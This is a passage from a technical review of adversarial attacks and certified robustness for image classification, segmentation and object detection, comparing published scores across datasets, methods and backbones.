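The image-wise result is less certain because the full results in the supplement contain an anomaly. The weakest attack on the tiny model lowers pixel accuracy only from 92.75% to 92.37% and class-wise mIoU from 72.09% to 69.07%, but it lowers image-wise mIoU from 74.07% to 20.02%. Erased objects can't explain this drop. If a photograph is three quarters background and shows one class of object, a model that misses the object completely still has an image-wise mIoU of (0.75 + 0)/2 = 37.5%, and its pixel accuracy is 75%, not 92%. The other models have no such drop. On the PSPNet trained only on PGD-attacked images, the weakest attack lowers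 accuracy by 2 points and image-wise mIoU by 4.

One possible explanation is that the attacked score counts classes that aren't in the photograph as zeros. Something similar may have happened with the foreground-only scores. Even without an attack, ignoring the background cuts the tiny model's image-wise mIoU from 74% to 42%, about what would happen if the background stayed in the average with a score of zero. Halmosi and colleagues may also have calculated the clean and attacked scores of the SEA-AT models in different ways.

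The anomaly affects the main conclusion. If the image-wise score is measured from the weakest attack's 20.02%, the ten attacks together leave 66% of it, compared with 47% of the class-wise score measured from 69.07%. The numbers then no longer show a bias towards large objects, and the only remaining evidence is a few example pictures. The bias is plausible, but someone should recalculate the scores with the public code before relying on the figure of 13%.

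### Whether newer models do better

Researchers still use DDC-AT models as a reference. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues chose the DDC-AT version of PSPNet as their strongest robust model for Cityscapes, although Halmosi and colleagues had reduced such a model's score to almost zero at 8/255.

Song and colleagues still train on clean and attacked images together, minimising the sum of the two losses. Their best DeepLabV3 for VOC loses less than 5 points of clean mIoU and keeps a moderate score under a short attack, the same combination that made Halmosi and colleagues suspicious of earlier models. A stronger set of attacks would be needed to tell whether the newer models are different.

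*SegPAR* (2026) found that adversarial training, including DDC-AT, gave substantial protection on Cityscapes but only marginal protection on VOC. Its attack changes only a few pixels and uses only the model's predicted classes, not its gradients. The paper suggests that Cityscapes' larger images partly explain the difference, because they give such an attack more places to search. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the near-zero scores on Cityscapes, since a model can resist this attack and still fail completely against an attacker who has its weights.

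In their standard forms, mIoU, pixel accuracy and mean accuracy per class all pool pixels over the whole test set, so all three can miss the loss of small objects. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between them, but because they share this weakness, the correlation does not show that the choice of score hardly matters.

Neither this benchmark nor Matyasko and colleagues report image-wise mIoU, and Song and colleagues give a single mIoU without explaining how they averaged it, so there is no evidence yet that robust models from 2025 and 2026 do better on the image-wise score. Evaluators could add this score without running new attacks, because they can calculate it from the pixel counts they already collect for class-wise mIoU.

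## Certificates: proving that no attack within the budget succeeds

Halmosi and colleagues reduced several models' scores to almost zero by using stronger attacks than earlier evaluators had. Someone else might do the same to the other models they tested, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays the same for every perturbation up to a stated size, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which the evaluator has such a proof.

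An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, an attack breaks 30 of those, and a certificate covers 35 of the other 50. The true robust accuracy is then between 35% and 50%. The remaining 15 images have neither a known successful perturbation nor a proof of robustness, and a better attack or a tighter certificate might settle them.

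### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificate for large networks comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Exact verification methods existed at the time, but none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the base classifier predicts most often when random noise is added to the image. To certify one image, the evaluator does the following:

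1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, classify them, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count in the candidate's favour.
3. Calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence, and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of any other class.
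4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the candidate and its certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius, in the ℓ2 norm, is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier predicts "dog" for 90,300 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound $p_A$ is then about 0.90. Cohen and colleagues set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, here 0.10, which gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the evaluator could show that no other class has a probability above 0.05, the radius would be 0.73.

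The formula works because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the copies classified as "dog" all lie on the side that the cloud is moving away from, and the probability of "dog" falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a perturbation of 0.3 lowers this worst-case probability from 90% to 75%, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where "dog" could lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Most networks are probably not the worst case, so a smoothed classifier is often more robust than its certificate guarantees.

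The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, $p_A$ stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii:

| Method | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | – | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
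| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, 2025 | – | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.2 | – | 22.4 | – | – |

Each row combines models tuned for different radii, so no single model reaches all the scores in its row.

The base classifier has to recognise objects through heavy noise, since a σ of 0.5 is half the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, which lowered its clean accuracy to between 44% and 67%, depending on σ. Later researchers instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier, usually a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier.

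In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly and returns images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that made the denoised images especially confusing to the classifier, then trained it on those images. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 74%, compared with 68% for a classifier trained on randomly chosen noise. But they certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the gain is six images, and the margin of error on the 74% is about 9 points.

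Like LipSSD, LipNeXt uses a Lipschitz constraint, but it constrains the whole classifier and so obtains a certificate. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ and its highest logit exceeds the next by $m$, no perturbation smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the prediction. With $L=1$ and $m=0.3$, this bound, the certified radius, is 0.21. The certificate requires only one run of the network and holds with certainty, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

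Such networks long performed poorly on ImageNet because the constraint made them hard to enlarge. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached two billion parameters by replacing convolutions with simple shifts of the features, which preserve distances exactly and need little computation. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz model to 22.4%, still far below the 64% from smoothing. The model's clean accuracy is only 41.0%.

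*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling in randomized smoothing with an analytic approximation and reports that certification is almost ten times faster.

### Certifying a segmentation

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) explains why smoothing doesn't carry over directly to segmentation. An evaluator could treat the entire output as one class, but then a single pixel whose label changes with the noise can prevent any output from getting a majority. Certifying each pixel separately lets errors accumulate. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the two million pixels of a full-size Cityscapes image could produce about 2,000 false certificates.

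Fischer and colleagues solved both problems with SegCertify, which certifies a pixel only if one class has a probability above a threshold τ. All certified pixels share the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. The method leaves the other pixels undecided, so they can't affect the certificate for the rest. Many of these are on the borders between objects, where noise easily changes the predicted class.

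SegCertify also corrects for the number of pixels, so that the chance of even one false certificate in the image stays below 0.1%. The simplest correction divides this 0.1% by the number of pixels. With 100 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel would then need the same class in at least 98 copies to be certified. Fischer and colleagues used a somewhat less strict correction, but some pixels remain undecided only because there are too few copies.

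They tested 100 Cityscapes images (scores in percent):

| Image size inside the network | ℓ2 radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Undecided pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary model | none | 97 | 81 | 0 |
| Full | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 |
| Full | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Half | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 |
| Quarter | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 |

The half-size version does much better at 0.34 because shrinking the noisy image before it enters the network averages out some of the noise. Certifying a full-size image took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for an ordinary prediction.

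The mIoU is not guaranteed the way the accuracy is. A certified pixel stays correct under attack, but an undecided one could change to a wrong class, which would add a false positive and lower that class's IoU. The study's second dataset was the 59-class Pascal Context, not the 21-class VOC task that most attack studies use. Certified accuracy on Pascal Context reached 55% at a budget of 0.17.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, instead built a Lipschitz-constrained DeepLabV3. Their certificate uses the fact that an attacker has to fool all pixels with one perturbation. Each pixel ω has its own radius $R_\omega$, calculated from its logits as for a classifier, and an attacker with budget ε can change a set of pixels only if

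$$\sum_{\omega\ \text{changed}} R_\omega^2\ \le\ \varepsilon^2$$

To find the worst case, the evaluator sorts the correctly classified pixels from least to most robust and adds up their squared radii until the total reaches the squared budget. Suppose every pixel has a radius of 0.001 and the budget is 0.1. No pixel's prediction is certified on its own, because the budget exceeds every radius. But changing each prediction uses at least 0.000001 of the squared budget of 0.01, so the attacker can change at most 10,000 predictions, about 1% of the pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image.

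On Cityscapes images of that size, Massena and colleagues compared their method with SegCertify on an unconstrained network. They counted undecided pixels as errors:

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 0.10 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| SegCertify, 80 samples | 0.10 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| Lipschitz | 0.17 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| SegCertify, 60 samples | 0.17 | 38.9% | 60 s |
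| SegCertify, 120 samples | 0.17 | 84.8% | 63 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster and only slightly worse at the smaller radius. SegCertify performs better at a radius of 0.17 if it has enough samples. An earlier attempt to improve on SegCertify, *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022), used 153,600 samples per pixel on Cityscapes but did not outperform it.

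Certified pixel accuracy guarantees little about small objects. At 81.8%, about 190,000 pixels of a 1024 by 1024 image have no guarantee. These include pixels the model misclassified before any attack, and they could include every pedestrian in the scene. Massena and colleagues show how to certify a single class. On endoscopy images, with a budget of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the model would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels.

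### Why detectors are hard to certify

A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change with the noise, so there is no fixed set of answers to vote on. Duplicate removal makes this worse, because when two overlapping boxes have almost equal confidence, a tiny change decides which one is kept. Box coordinates are also continuous, so they have no majority value. To guarantee enough overlap with the true box, a certificate must limit how far all four edges can move together.

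Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, smoothed the final output of the whole detector. They added random noise to 2,000 copies of each image, denoised them, and ran the detector on each copy. They then grouped the boxes by class and location to match them across copies, and took the median of each coordinate. A few stray boxes barely affect the median, though they can shift an average a lot.

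With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.36, no attack can move the median coordinate outside the range between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the coordinates from the unattacked noisy copies. The evaluator tries all combinations of the extreme edge positions and certifies the box if the lowest IoU is above 0.5 and the class cannot change. If the predicted box matches a true box of 100 by 100 pixels and each edge can move by 10 pixels, the lowest IoU is 0.64 and the box passes. It fails if each edge can move by 15 pixels, because the lowest IoU drops to 0.49.

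On COCO, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's mAP@50 without an attack from 48.7% to about 32%, and the certified score was about 4%. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with DAG, its recall fell by 1.1%. The true robustness could be almost anywhere between the certified bound and the attack result. The certificate is probably loose, but DAG took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, so a stronger attack might lower recall further.

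In 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described certified defences for detection as at an early stage. The only earlier Lipschitz-constrained detector they found was a two-class model for maritime images, and it had no certificates. None of these studies certifies a detector on VOC.

### How far certified radii are from attack budgets

Most attacks on ImageNet and Cityscapes use an ℓ∞ budget, while these certificates use ℓ2. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of colour values, gives the largest ℓ∞ budget that the certificate fully covers:

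| Dataset and image size | Certified ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ budget covered | Usual ℓ∞ attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 1.0 | 0.66 levels | 4 levels |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 3.0 | 2.0 levels | 4 levels |
| Cityscapes, 2048×1024 | 0.17 | 0.017 levels | 8 levels |
| Cityscapes, 2048×1024 | 0.82 | 0.083 levels | 8 levels |

On ImageNet, the best smoothed model has 29% certified accuracy at half the usual attack budget, while the best adversarially trained model kept 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the full budget. Certifying the full budget of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even if the model predicted the same class for all 100,000 noisy samples, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole brightness range.

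The gap is smaller if the attack also uses ℓ2. At a budget of 2, Singh and colleagues' vision transformer had 56% robust accuracy under attack, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 40% for a different model, so the two numbers aren't upper and lower bounds on the same model's robustness.

On Cityscapes, the usual ℓ∞ attack budget is about 460 times the largest ℓ∞ change that an ℓ2 radius of 0.17 fully covers. Halmosi and colleagues found that even ordinary segmentation models withstood ℓ∞ changes below about 0.25 levels, which is 15 times what the radius covers. But the radius also covers a change of 43 levels to a single colour value, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. For detection, the certificates and attacks can be compared directly because both use ℓ2. Chiang and colleagues certified a radius of 0.36, while Lébé and colleagues attacked VOC detectors with budgets of 3 and 5.

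Tighter proofs could close part of the gap between certificates and attack results. On photographs of pets, Massena and colleagues found that the two were close at small budgets, but the difference grew with the budget. Their bound assumes an attacker can produce any change in the output up to a certain size, although many such changes are impossible in practice. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows the gap for smoothing by using information about the base classifier's Lipschitz constant.

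### What lies outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only the kind of change it was proved for. Turning ten black pixels white is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 5.5, which is larger than any radius in the tables, so the guarantee does not cover a small bright spot. Rotating the photograph slightly or shifting it sideways can also change many colour values by a large amount. Fischer and colleagues adapted smoothing to rotations of 3D point clouds, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, describes certificates for text in which the size of a change is the number of edits to the input. In each case, the evaluator has to choose the kind of change in advance.

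A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed model. If a developer certifies a classifier using 100,000 noisy copies of each image and then deploys the base classifier without noise, the guarantee doesn't cover the deployed model. The developer can deploy the smoothed model with fewer samples, but it will sometimes abstain. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker within the certified radius can make the model abstain much more often by pushing the probability of the top class close to one half.

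A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Wrong labels distort certified accuracy just as they distort robust accuracy. Because a system in use has no labels to check against, Massena and colleagues also offer a certificate that compares the output under attack with the model's output on the clean image. If the model mistakes a pedestrian for road, this certificate can guarantee that no small perturbation will change the mistake.

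## Comparing attack success across tasks and datasets

Attacks and certificates both produce a percentage at a stated budget, but these scores alone can't show that, say, detectors are more vulnerable than classifiers, because accuracy, mAP and mIoU measure different things. Even within one task, changing the dataset can reverse the order of two results. Some findings do carry over between tasks, and most of them concern the backbone.

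### What differs when ε is equal

**The unit of success.** Evaluators count whole images for a classifier, pixels for a segmentation model and ranked boxes for a detector.

Scores under attack are hard to compare across tasks because a model that ignores the image scores much higher on some tasks than on others. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.1% on ImageNet, and a detector that returns no boxes scores 0%, but a segmentation model that labels all of VOC as background gets 74% of the pixels right. A score of 70% under attack is therefore excellent for an ImageNet classifier, but a 70% pixel accuracy on VOC is worse than labeling everything as background.

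A 473 by 473 pixel VOC crop has 4.5 times as many colour values as a 224 by 224 ImageNet input. But the ImageNet attacker can use all 150,528 values to change a single prediction, while the VOC attacker has only three values per prediction.

The available attacks differ in strength across tasks, and weaker attacks give looser upper bounds on robustness. If a detector scores 40% under a short PGD run and a classifier scores 35% under AutoAttack, we can't tell from these scores which is more robust. Segmentation models once looked more robust than classifiers largely because they were tested with weaker attacks.

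A model that scores 93% on clean images can lose more points under attack than one that scores 40%. Dividing by the clean score corrects for this but favors models that do badly on clean images.

### One backbone in three tasks

ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network about as large as ResNet-50, is a good test case because researchers have trained robust versions of it for all three tasks. The classifier and segmentation model below come from Croce and colleagues, and Matyasko and colleagues measured the segmentation scores. The detector comes from *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023). All scores are percentages, and the attack budget is ℓ∞ 4/255.

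| Model | Attack | Score | Clean | Attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | AutoAttack | accuracy | 72.7 | 49.5 | 68 |
| VOC segmentation (UPerNet) | TsallisPGD, 300 steps | pixel accuracy | 92.7 | 88.7 | 96 |
| VOC segmentation (UPerNet) | TsallisPGD, 300 steps | mIoU | 75.2 | 64.7 | 86 |
| COCO detection (Faster R-CNN) | PGD, 20 steps | mAP@50 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 58 |

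These models were trained separately. Croce and colleagues started their segmentation model from the robust ImageNet classifier's weights, then trained the whole network adversarially on VOC, which changed the backbone's weights. Li and colleagues started from a different robust ConvNeXt-T, with 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and trained on COCO.

The ranking of the tasks by robustness depends on what counts as a successful attack. In the table, segmentation appears the most robust and detection the least. The attack on the classifier succeeds on 32% of the images the classifier originally got right, while the attack on the segmentation model lowers pixel accuracy by 4 points, or about 8,900 pixels per image on average. If turning a single correct pixel wrong counted as success, the segmentation attack's success rate would probably be close to 100%. If success instead required 99% of an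 image's pixels to be wrong, as it did for Rony and colleagues, the rate could not exceed 11.4%, because only 11.3% of all pixels are wrong. The classifier's 32% lies between these two figures, so the same perturbations can make segmentation look far more or far less vulnerable than classification.

At the larger budget of 8/255, the segmentation model's mIoU falls to 39.0%, about half its clean value. Its pixel accuracy falls to 72.8%, slightly less than a model that predicts only background would get on the full validation set. The choice of attack also starts to matter at this budget, where the ensemble SEA lowers mIoU to 34.6%. At 4/255, SEA does no better than TsallisPGD alone.

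The detector's low share is also hard to interpret. The attack on it was much shorter than those on the other two models, which favours the detector, but COCO has 80 classes and many small objects. The table does not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the dataset.

A fair comparison would use the same photographs for every task and one measure that applies to all of them, such as whether the model still recognizes a person who is in the picture. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) come closest in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately, on the same 1,000 street scenes from the driving dataset BDD100K, and scored both groups by mAP. With 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, the detectors fell from around 30% to between 0.01% and 1.5%, and the segmentation models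 from around 20% to between 0.01% and 2.8%. Both groups scored too close to zero to rank the tasks, though a smaller perturbation budget might separate them.

### The same design on VOC and Cityscapes

Comparing two datasets within one task removes some of these problems, since the unit and the attack can stay the same. Matyasko and colleagues attacked PSPNet models with a ResNet-50 backbone on both VOC and Cityscapes. They tested ordinary models and models trained with DDC-AT, the defence that failed completely at 8/255 in earlier tests. These are the mIoU scores under TsallisPGD, in percent:

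| ℓ∞ budget | VOC, ordinary | Cityscapes, ordinary | VOC, DDC-AT | Cityscapes, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.9 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 64.7 |
| 0.25/255 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 33.2 | 32.8 |
| 0.5/255 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| 1/255 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

At 0.25/255, the ordinary model keeps 15% of its clean mIoU on VOC and 8% on Cityscapes. The clean VOC mIoU of 85.9% looks too high, because the DDC-AT version has a higher pixel accuracy (94.1% against 91.9%) but an mIoU 9 points lower, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists 76.9% for an undefended PSPNet on VOC. If the clean mIoU were 76.9%, the model would keep 17% of it on VOC, still more than the 8% on Cityscapes.

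The ordinary model had a higher mIoU on VOC than on Cityscapes under all six attack losses that Matyasko and colleagues tried, so the gap isn't specific to one attack either.

Several things could explain it:

- Cityscapes has rare classes of thin or small objects, such as poles and traffic lights, whose IoU could collapse early and pull down the mean. This can't be the main reason, because the gap in pixel accuracy, which rare classes hardly affect, is even larger: 32.4% on VOC and 7.2% on Cityscapes.
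- VOC is mostly background, a broad class that may be harder to push a pixel out of. The attack still succeeds on many background pixels, since accuracy ends up far below 74%.
- Cityscapes images are usually larger, so the attacker has more values to change.
- Street scenes resemble each other more than Flickr photographs do, which was Arnab and colleagues' guess when they saw a similar gap. A model trained on less varied images may rely on details that are easy to disturb.
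- Each dataset has its own set of trained weights, and with one model per dataset, part of the gap could be chance.

The DDC-AT results are evidence against the idea that Cityscapes is inherently harder to defend. With this training, the gap between the datasets almost disappears at 0.25/255, and the Cityscapes model does better at 0.5/255. Similarly, Halmosi and colleagues' PSPNets trained only on PGD-attacked images kept 22% of their clean mIoU on VOC and 50% on Cityscapes at 8/255. Ordinary models therefore seem to be more robust on VOC, and adversarially trained ones on Cityscapes.

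One possible reason is that street scenes have a fixed layout. Even when an attack makes the details of an image unreliable, a model can predict road at the bottom and sky at the top and often be right. On VOC the only safe prediction is background, which scores 3.5% mIoU. This explanation is speculative, but an evaluator could easily test it by scoring the most common class at each pixel position as if it were a model's output, then checking how much of the robust models' mIoU under attack it accounts for.

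Comparisons between detection datasets can mislead simply because the attack strengths differ. Li and colleagues attacked their robust Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone at 8/255 on VOC and 4/255 on COCO, following the custom for each dataset. The model keeps 46% of its clean mAP@50 on VOC and 52% on COCO, but because the COCO attack was weaker, this difference doesn't by itself show that COCO is slightly easier to defend.

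### What the largest benchmark can rank

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (May 2025) is the most ambitious attempt at comparison. It reports 6,139 evaluations, 2,052 on 76 segmentation models and 4,087 on 61 detectors. The evaluations cover both attacks and common corruptions such as fog and blur.

The team compared segmentation models on ADE20K and Cityscapes to see whether results carry over between datasets. Clean scores on the two datasets correlated strongly, but scores under corruption and ℓ2 attacks correlated only weakly. Under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, nearly all the scores were too close to zero to correlate. The team concludes that future work can save computation by testing on fewer datasets, especially for clean performance. This is reasonable for clean scores, but the plots give little support for skipping a dataset when measuring robustness.

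VOC does not appear in this comparison. The team found only two detection models trained on VOC and tested them on clean and corrupted images, but not under attack. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether a detector's robustness on COCO predicts its robustness on VOC.

On ADE20K, the team also found a strong correlation between segmentation models' clean scores and their scores under ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 budget was probably 64/255. An attack that small hardly changes the images, so scores under it will correlate with clean scores. The team found that detectors with better clean performance did not reliably perform better under attack.

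The team gives two reasons for using only generic attacks such as PGD on detectors. Attacks designed for detectors would have to be adapted to each architecture, which could make the comparison unfair. The benchmark is also meant to compare models with each other, so it doesn't need the lowest possible score for each one.

The second reason holds only if a stronger attack would lower all the scores without changing their order. There is some evidence for this in segmentation, where the benchmark's scores under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD correlate strongly unless they are close to zero. But those three attacks differ only in how they weight the pixels.

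For detectors, Li and colleagues' results are a clear counterexample. They trained three detectors adversarially, all with the same robust ResNet-50 backbone: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. They then ran 20-step PGD on three different losses. The table gives mAP@50 on COCO at 4/255:

| Detector | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Both, weighted by class | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
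| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 | 25.5 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 | 27.4 |

A different detector ranks first under each loss. An evaluator who used only the localisation loss would choose FCOS, which has the lowest worst-case score of the three detectors.

An attack's step size can change how detectors rank. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* reported 41.5% mAP on VOC under classification PGD at 8/255, with steps as large as the whole budget. When Li and colleagues attacked the released model with steps a quarter of that size, its mAP fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended SSD. Under the same attack, a detector trained with the older method MTD kept 19.6%. The released model relies on a component that recognises attacked images. According to Li and colleagues, this component works only when the perturbation is large, so an attack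 that takes several small steps can evade it.

There is a similar case in segmentation. In a table of adversarially trained models in the benchmark's appendix, the DDC-AT PSPNet scores 23.0% mIoU on VOC after ten steps of CosPGD, not far below the 34.6% that Croce and colleagues' UPerNet scores under SEA. But under SEA at the same budget, the DDC-AT model scores 0.0%.

A generic attack is therefore much better at exposing weak models than at identifying strong ones. If 20 steps of PGD reduce a detector's mAP to zero, the detector is fragile, whatever a better attack might show. If a detector does well, it may be robust, or PGD may be poorly suited to attacking it, as happened with Mask2Former. The benchmark's low scores can be trusted, but the detectors it lists as most reliable still need to be tested with other attacks.

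### Robust ImageNet backbones

Robustness learned on ImageNet carries over to other tasks surprisingly well. Developers normally start a detector or segmentation model from a backbone trained on clean ImageNet images, and most earlier defences kept this habit and introduced attacked images only in the later training. Croce and colleagues for segmentation, and Li and colleagues for detection, started from adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers instead. All models in the table then went through adversarial training on the new task. The scores under attack are mIoU for segmentation and mAP@50 for detection, in percent:

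| Task | Model | Budget | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC segmentation | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 4/255 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| VOC segmentation | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-S | 4/255 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| ADE20K segmentation | UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T | 4/255 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| ADE20K segmentation | Segmenter, ViT-S | 4/255 | 11.1 | 14.9 |
| VOC detection | SSD | 8/255 | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| VOC detection | Faster R-CNN | 8/255 | 19.0 | 32.2 |
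| COCO detection | Faster R-CNN | 4/255 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| COCO detection | DN-DETR | 4/255 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The robust backbone performs better in every row. It also improves the clean scores in these experiments. For example, Faster R-CNN on VOC rises from 58.5% to 69.7%, though an undefended Faster R-CNN reaches 80.4%.

Li and colleagues' recipe combines a robust backbone with a different optimiser and a tenth of the usual learning rate for the backbone. Their ablation on VOC separates these effects. With the old optimiser and learning rate, switching to the robust backbone raises mAP under attack from 19.0% to 29.0%, so most of the gain comes from the backbone. Freezing the robust backbone and training only the rest of the detector still gives 30.0%, but training everything with the new optimiser at the full learning rate gives only 21.2%. The detector can apparently use the backbone's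 robustness from ImageNet almost as it is, though training the backbone at too high a learning rate can remove most of that robustness.

The two groups disagree about whether longer training could replace the robust backbone. Croce and colleagues trained the UPerNet with an ordinary ConvNeXt-T for 300 epochs instead of 50 and reached 64.8% mIoU at 4/255 and 35.1% at 8/255. With the robust backbone, 50 epochs gave 64.9% and 34.6%. This suggests that the robust backbone saves five sixths of the training epochs but doesn't increase the robustness the model can reach. Li and colleagues also trained longer from an ordinary backbone, but the gains were small and the detector stayed far behind one with a robust backbone. They argue that adversarial training needs more data than detection datasets contain. The groups used different models, tasks and training attacks, so either result could be specific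 to its setting.

The saving matters because each attack step adds about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so five-step adversarial training takes roughly six times as much computation as normal training. Producing the robust ImageNet classifier also takes a lot of computation, but developers can download one from RobustBench.

A more robust classifier also tends to make a better backbone. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T had 48.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 36.4%. Li and colleagues' three detectors scored 4.3 to 6.9 points higher on COCO under classification PGD with ConvNeXt-T than with ResNet-50. Detectors that shared a backbone differed by at most 2.5 points, so Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection-specific parts. They then moved computation from those parts into a deeper ConvNeXt-T, which raised mAP@50 under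 the same attack by another 0.8 to 1.6 points without slowing the detectors.

The order of backbones on ImageNet is only a rough guide to their order in segmentation. On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues' models follow the ImageNet order at 4/255, with ViT-S lowest in mIoU, then ConvNeXt-T, then ConvNeXt-S. At 8/255, the ViT-S model scores higher than the ConvNeXt-T model, with 5.3% against 4.9% mIoU and 33.3% against 26.4% pixel accuracy. The ViT-S model also uses a different decoder, so the backbone may not be the reason for the change in order.

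*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary backbones on unattacked images. The robust ones generally had higher average precision in detection and instance segmentation, though one ordinary baseline for COCO detection scored 0.07 points higher than the robust models.

### Attacks that cross from one task to another

A perturbation that disturbs a backbone's features may damage any models that share that backbone, whatever their tasks. Chen and colleagues tested this by running each perturbation on all eleven of their models. The table shows results for four of them, with mAP in percent. Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former are the instance segmentation models, and Swin-T is a transformer backbone.

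| Perturbation computed on | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.2 | 31.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 18.4 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 24.7 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone reduce Mask R-CNN with the same backbone to 8% of its clean mAP, but reduce Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone only to 53%. Changing the task protects a model much less than changing the backbone. The close relation between Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN could explain part of this, but perturbations from RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, cut Mask R-CNN's mAP even further, to 0.6%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern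 among robust COCO detectors, where perturbations transferred more easily between detector types than between backbones.

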